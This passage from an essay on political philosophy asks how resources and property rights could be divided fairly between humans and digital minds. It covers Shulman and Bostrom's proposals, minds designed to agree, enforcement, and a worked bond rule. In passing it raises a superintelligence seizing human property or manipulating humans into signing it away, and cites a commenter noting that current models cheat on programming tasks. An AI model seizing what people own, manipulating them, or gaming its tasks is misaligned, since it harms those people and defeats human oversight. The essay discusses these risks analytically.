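Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Part of their reply is that digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so treating a very different mind differently may reflect its needs. This reply does not justify favouring biological humans over an emulated human, whose mind works like ours, or over a super-beneficiary, whose needs may give it a stronger claim.

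Suppose a resident of the valley has her brain scanned and from then on exists only in a computer. If the valley reserves 10% of its resources for biological humans, she loses her share of that 10%, although she remembers her whole life there and still wants the same things. That looks very much like discrimination by what someone is made of, which Bostrom and Shulman's principles forbid. Under a minimum based on need, she might also receive less, but only because she no longer has to buy food. A rule against making a thousand copies of oneself in an afternoon would apply to her too, with good reason, because she could now make them.

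Shulman and Bostrom also compare a protected humanity with minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Support for the elderly and disabled people is the most useful comparison, because it is based on need and most people can expect to need it themselves. The royal family is a riskier precedent for humans, since a parliament could vote to end its privileges.

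Protecting humans still differs from racial supremacy, because supremacists used their power to take more from weaker people, while a human minimum would mainly matter when humans were few and weak. But humans would probably write the rule while they were still strong, and reserving 50% or 90% for humans then would be hard to distinguish from what the supremacists did.

### Minds designed to agree

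One way to make human protections last would be to create a large majority of digital minds who support them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that these minds should have very good lives and uphold the arrangement when designing their successors. This would also address the voting problem, since humans could then be outnumbered without endangering their protections.

The worry is that the designers would be manufacturing consent. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to editing an embryo's genes to guarantee that respect, because the child would have no chance to resist. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ from humans in two ways. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default to leave alone. A well-designed digital mind might also avoid the conflict that an engineered human could have between engineered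 desires and deeper ones.

Those points support designing a mind that cares about humans, but they don't make its agreement good evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that informed consent can't reliably protect AIs when someone has engineered that consent, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an exploited underclass. They would also avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created.

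The danger for a Lockean rule is that a firm could design persons who gladly waive their shares. On Steiner's theory, a right-holder can waive other people's duties, so the firm could cancel its whole debt to these persons by programming them to waive it. The valley could refuse to recognise any waiver that benefits a person's own maker. It could also test the rule by asking whether it would be fair to a digital person who did not already approve of it, such as the scanned resident.

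### Whether anyone would enforce it

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property claims are entries in government databases, and that owners keep their property only because someone with enough force protects it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so it could take what humans own, or persuade them to sign it away in a legally binding contract.

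Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs who owned property would have a reason not to rob other owners, even when it would be easy, because once expropriation becomes normal, everyone has to fear being next. *On Owning Galaxies* considers a similar argument and replies that AIs could respect one another's claims and still ignore human ones.

Whether AIs would seize human property may depend on how easily they could single it out. If humans and digital persons held shares in the same companies and funds, it would be hard to cancel the human shares without alarming the other shareholders. A tenth of the world's resources held in a separate account for humans would be much easier to seize. This counts in favour of equal shares over a reserved fraction, even though the reserved fraction would give humans more on paper.

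Another reply, from a commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, is that AI companies may succeed in making AIs that follow written instructions, such as to serve users well and obey the law. Today's economy could then develop gradually into the next one, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody has time to replace the system. Another commenter objects that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their instructions. AIs that did follow the law would benefit owners, but might also protect an unfair division of resources. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers whether benevolent AIs would level out human inequalities, but is not optimistic, because this would require companies to tell AIs to use their own moral judgment.

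Even without a coup, voters or officials could stop paying. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the worry that governments will lose interest in citizens whose work has no value. They reply that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people who do little paid work, especially the elderly. Goldstein and Salib similarly expect democracies to keep redistributing wealth, because leaders need the support of a majority. That need protects humans only if they make up a large enough part of the electorate, which depends on the voting rules.

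Trammell and Ho also rank payments by how much control they give the recipient. A basic income gives people very little control over the machines that produce the wealth, a state investment fund gives them somewhat more, and individually owned shares give them more still. Citizens would have the most control if each had a switch that shuts some of the machines down, which would work like a strike. Such switches would be indefensible on computers that run digital persons, because a human protesting a late payment could kill someone.

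Enforcement also has to last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and expropriations keep happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, no one could expect to live through them all. If a society has one such upheaval every hundred years, and digital minds make history run a thousand times faster, a human who lived for 80 years would face 800 of them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could enforce permanent agreements, and that two sides that distrust each other might build the enforcer together. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending an enforcer with every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. It would stop settlers from seizing others' resources and otherwise mostly leave them to govern themselves. The enforcer must be local because news of a theft could take millions of years to reach another galaxy. But a shared bug could affect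 every settlement at once, and a mistake in the rules could last forever. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules.

Doubts about enforcement are a reason to choose a rule that is harder to break, but they do not show that nobody has a claim. The Spanish were able to take the Aztecs' gold, but taking it was still theft. If people had claims only when they could enforce them, the thousand digital persons would have none on Monday, when the residents control everything, and the residents would lose theirs as soon as the digital persons became stronger. Even a perfectly obedient enforcer would need somebody to decide what each person should have.

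### One rule put through the checks

Suppose the valley adopts equal shares with a bond. Anyone who creates a person must first put $440,000 into a trust, and the new person receives the income. At a 5% return, each of the thousand new persons gets $22,000 a year, as much as each resident gets from the land, gas and sunlight.

Copying is no longer profitable, because the firm has to put up $440 million and cannot take the income. The trust must forbid the copies to sign the money over to the firm, because otherwise the firm could design them to do so. But human parents would also need $440,000 for each baby. The valley could allow everyone, human or digital, to create one person without a bond after living for twenty calendar years. A human couple could then have two children, and the thousand copies would add at most a thousand more every twenty years. Without the waiting period, each new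 copy could make another immediately, and there would be no limit on the number of copies made without a bond. A couple who wanted a third child would still need the money, which many parents would find outrageous.

The exemption makes the rule do worse on the second check. If the number of humans stays at a hundred, there could be 3,000 digital persons after forty years, and only the original thousand would have bonds. An equal payment would then be about $7,800, less than the $11,000 a human needs. The valley can fix this by guaranteeing everyone enough to live on before it divides the rest. That would cost each digital person about $106 a year and leave them with $7,700, still more than twice the cost of running a copy. At that rate of growth, their payments would cover their running costs for about a century, after which the valley would have to tighten the exemption.

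The guarantee protects humans because of what they need, so it also covers a digital person with unusually high costs. A firm could abuse this by designing persons who are expensive to run, unless the bond rises with the cost. The scanned resident would keep her equal share and lose only the extra money for food. The rule does better on this check than a fixed 10% for biological humans.

The rule is weakest on enforcement. The thousand could vote to abolish the guarantee unless changing it required separate majorities of humans and digital persons. Inspectors would have to search private computers for unregistered copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors who would report any crime and then erase their memories of everything else. The firm could still avoid posting a bond by moving its computers to the next valley and creating a million persons there. If claims to natural resources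 cross borders, as Tideman and Vallentyne argue, those persons would also have a claim on the first valley's gas.
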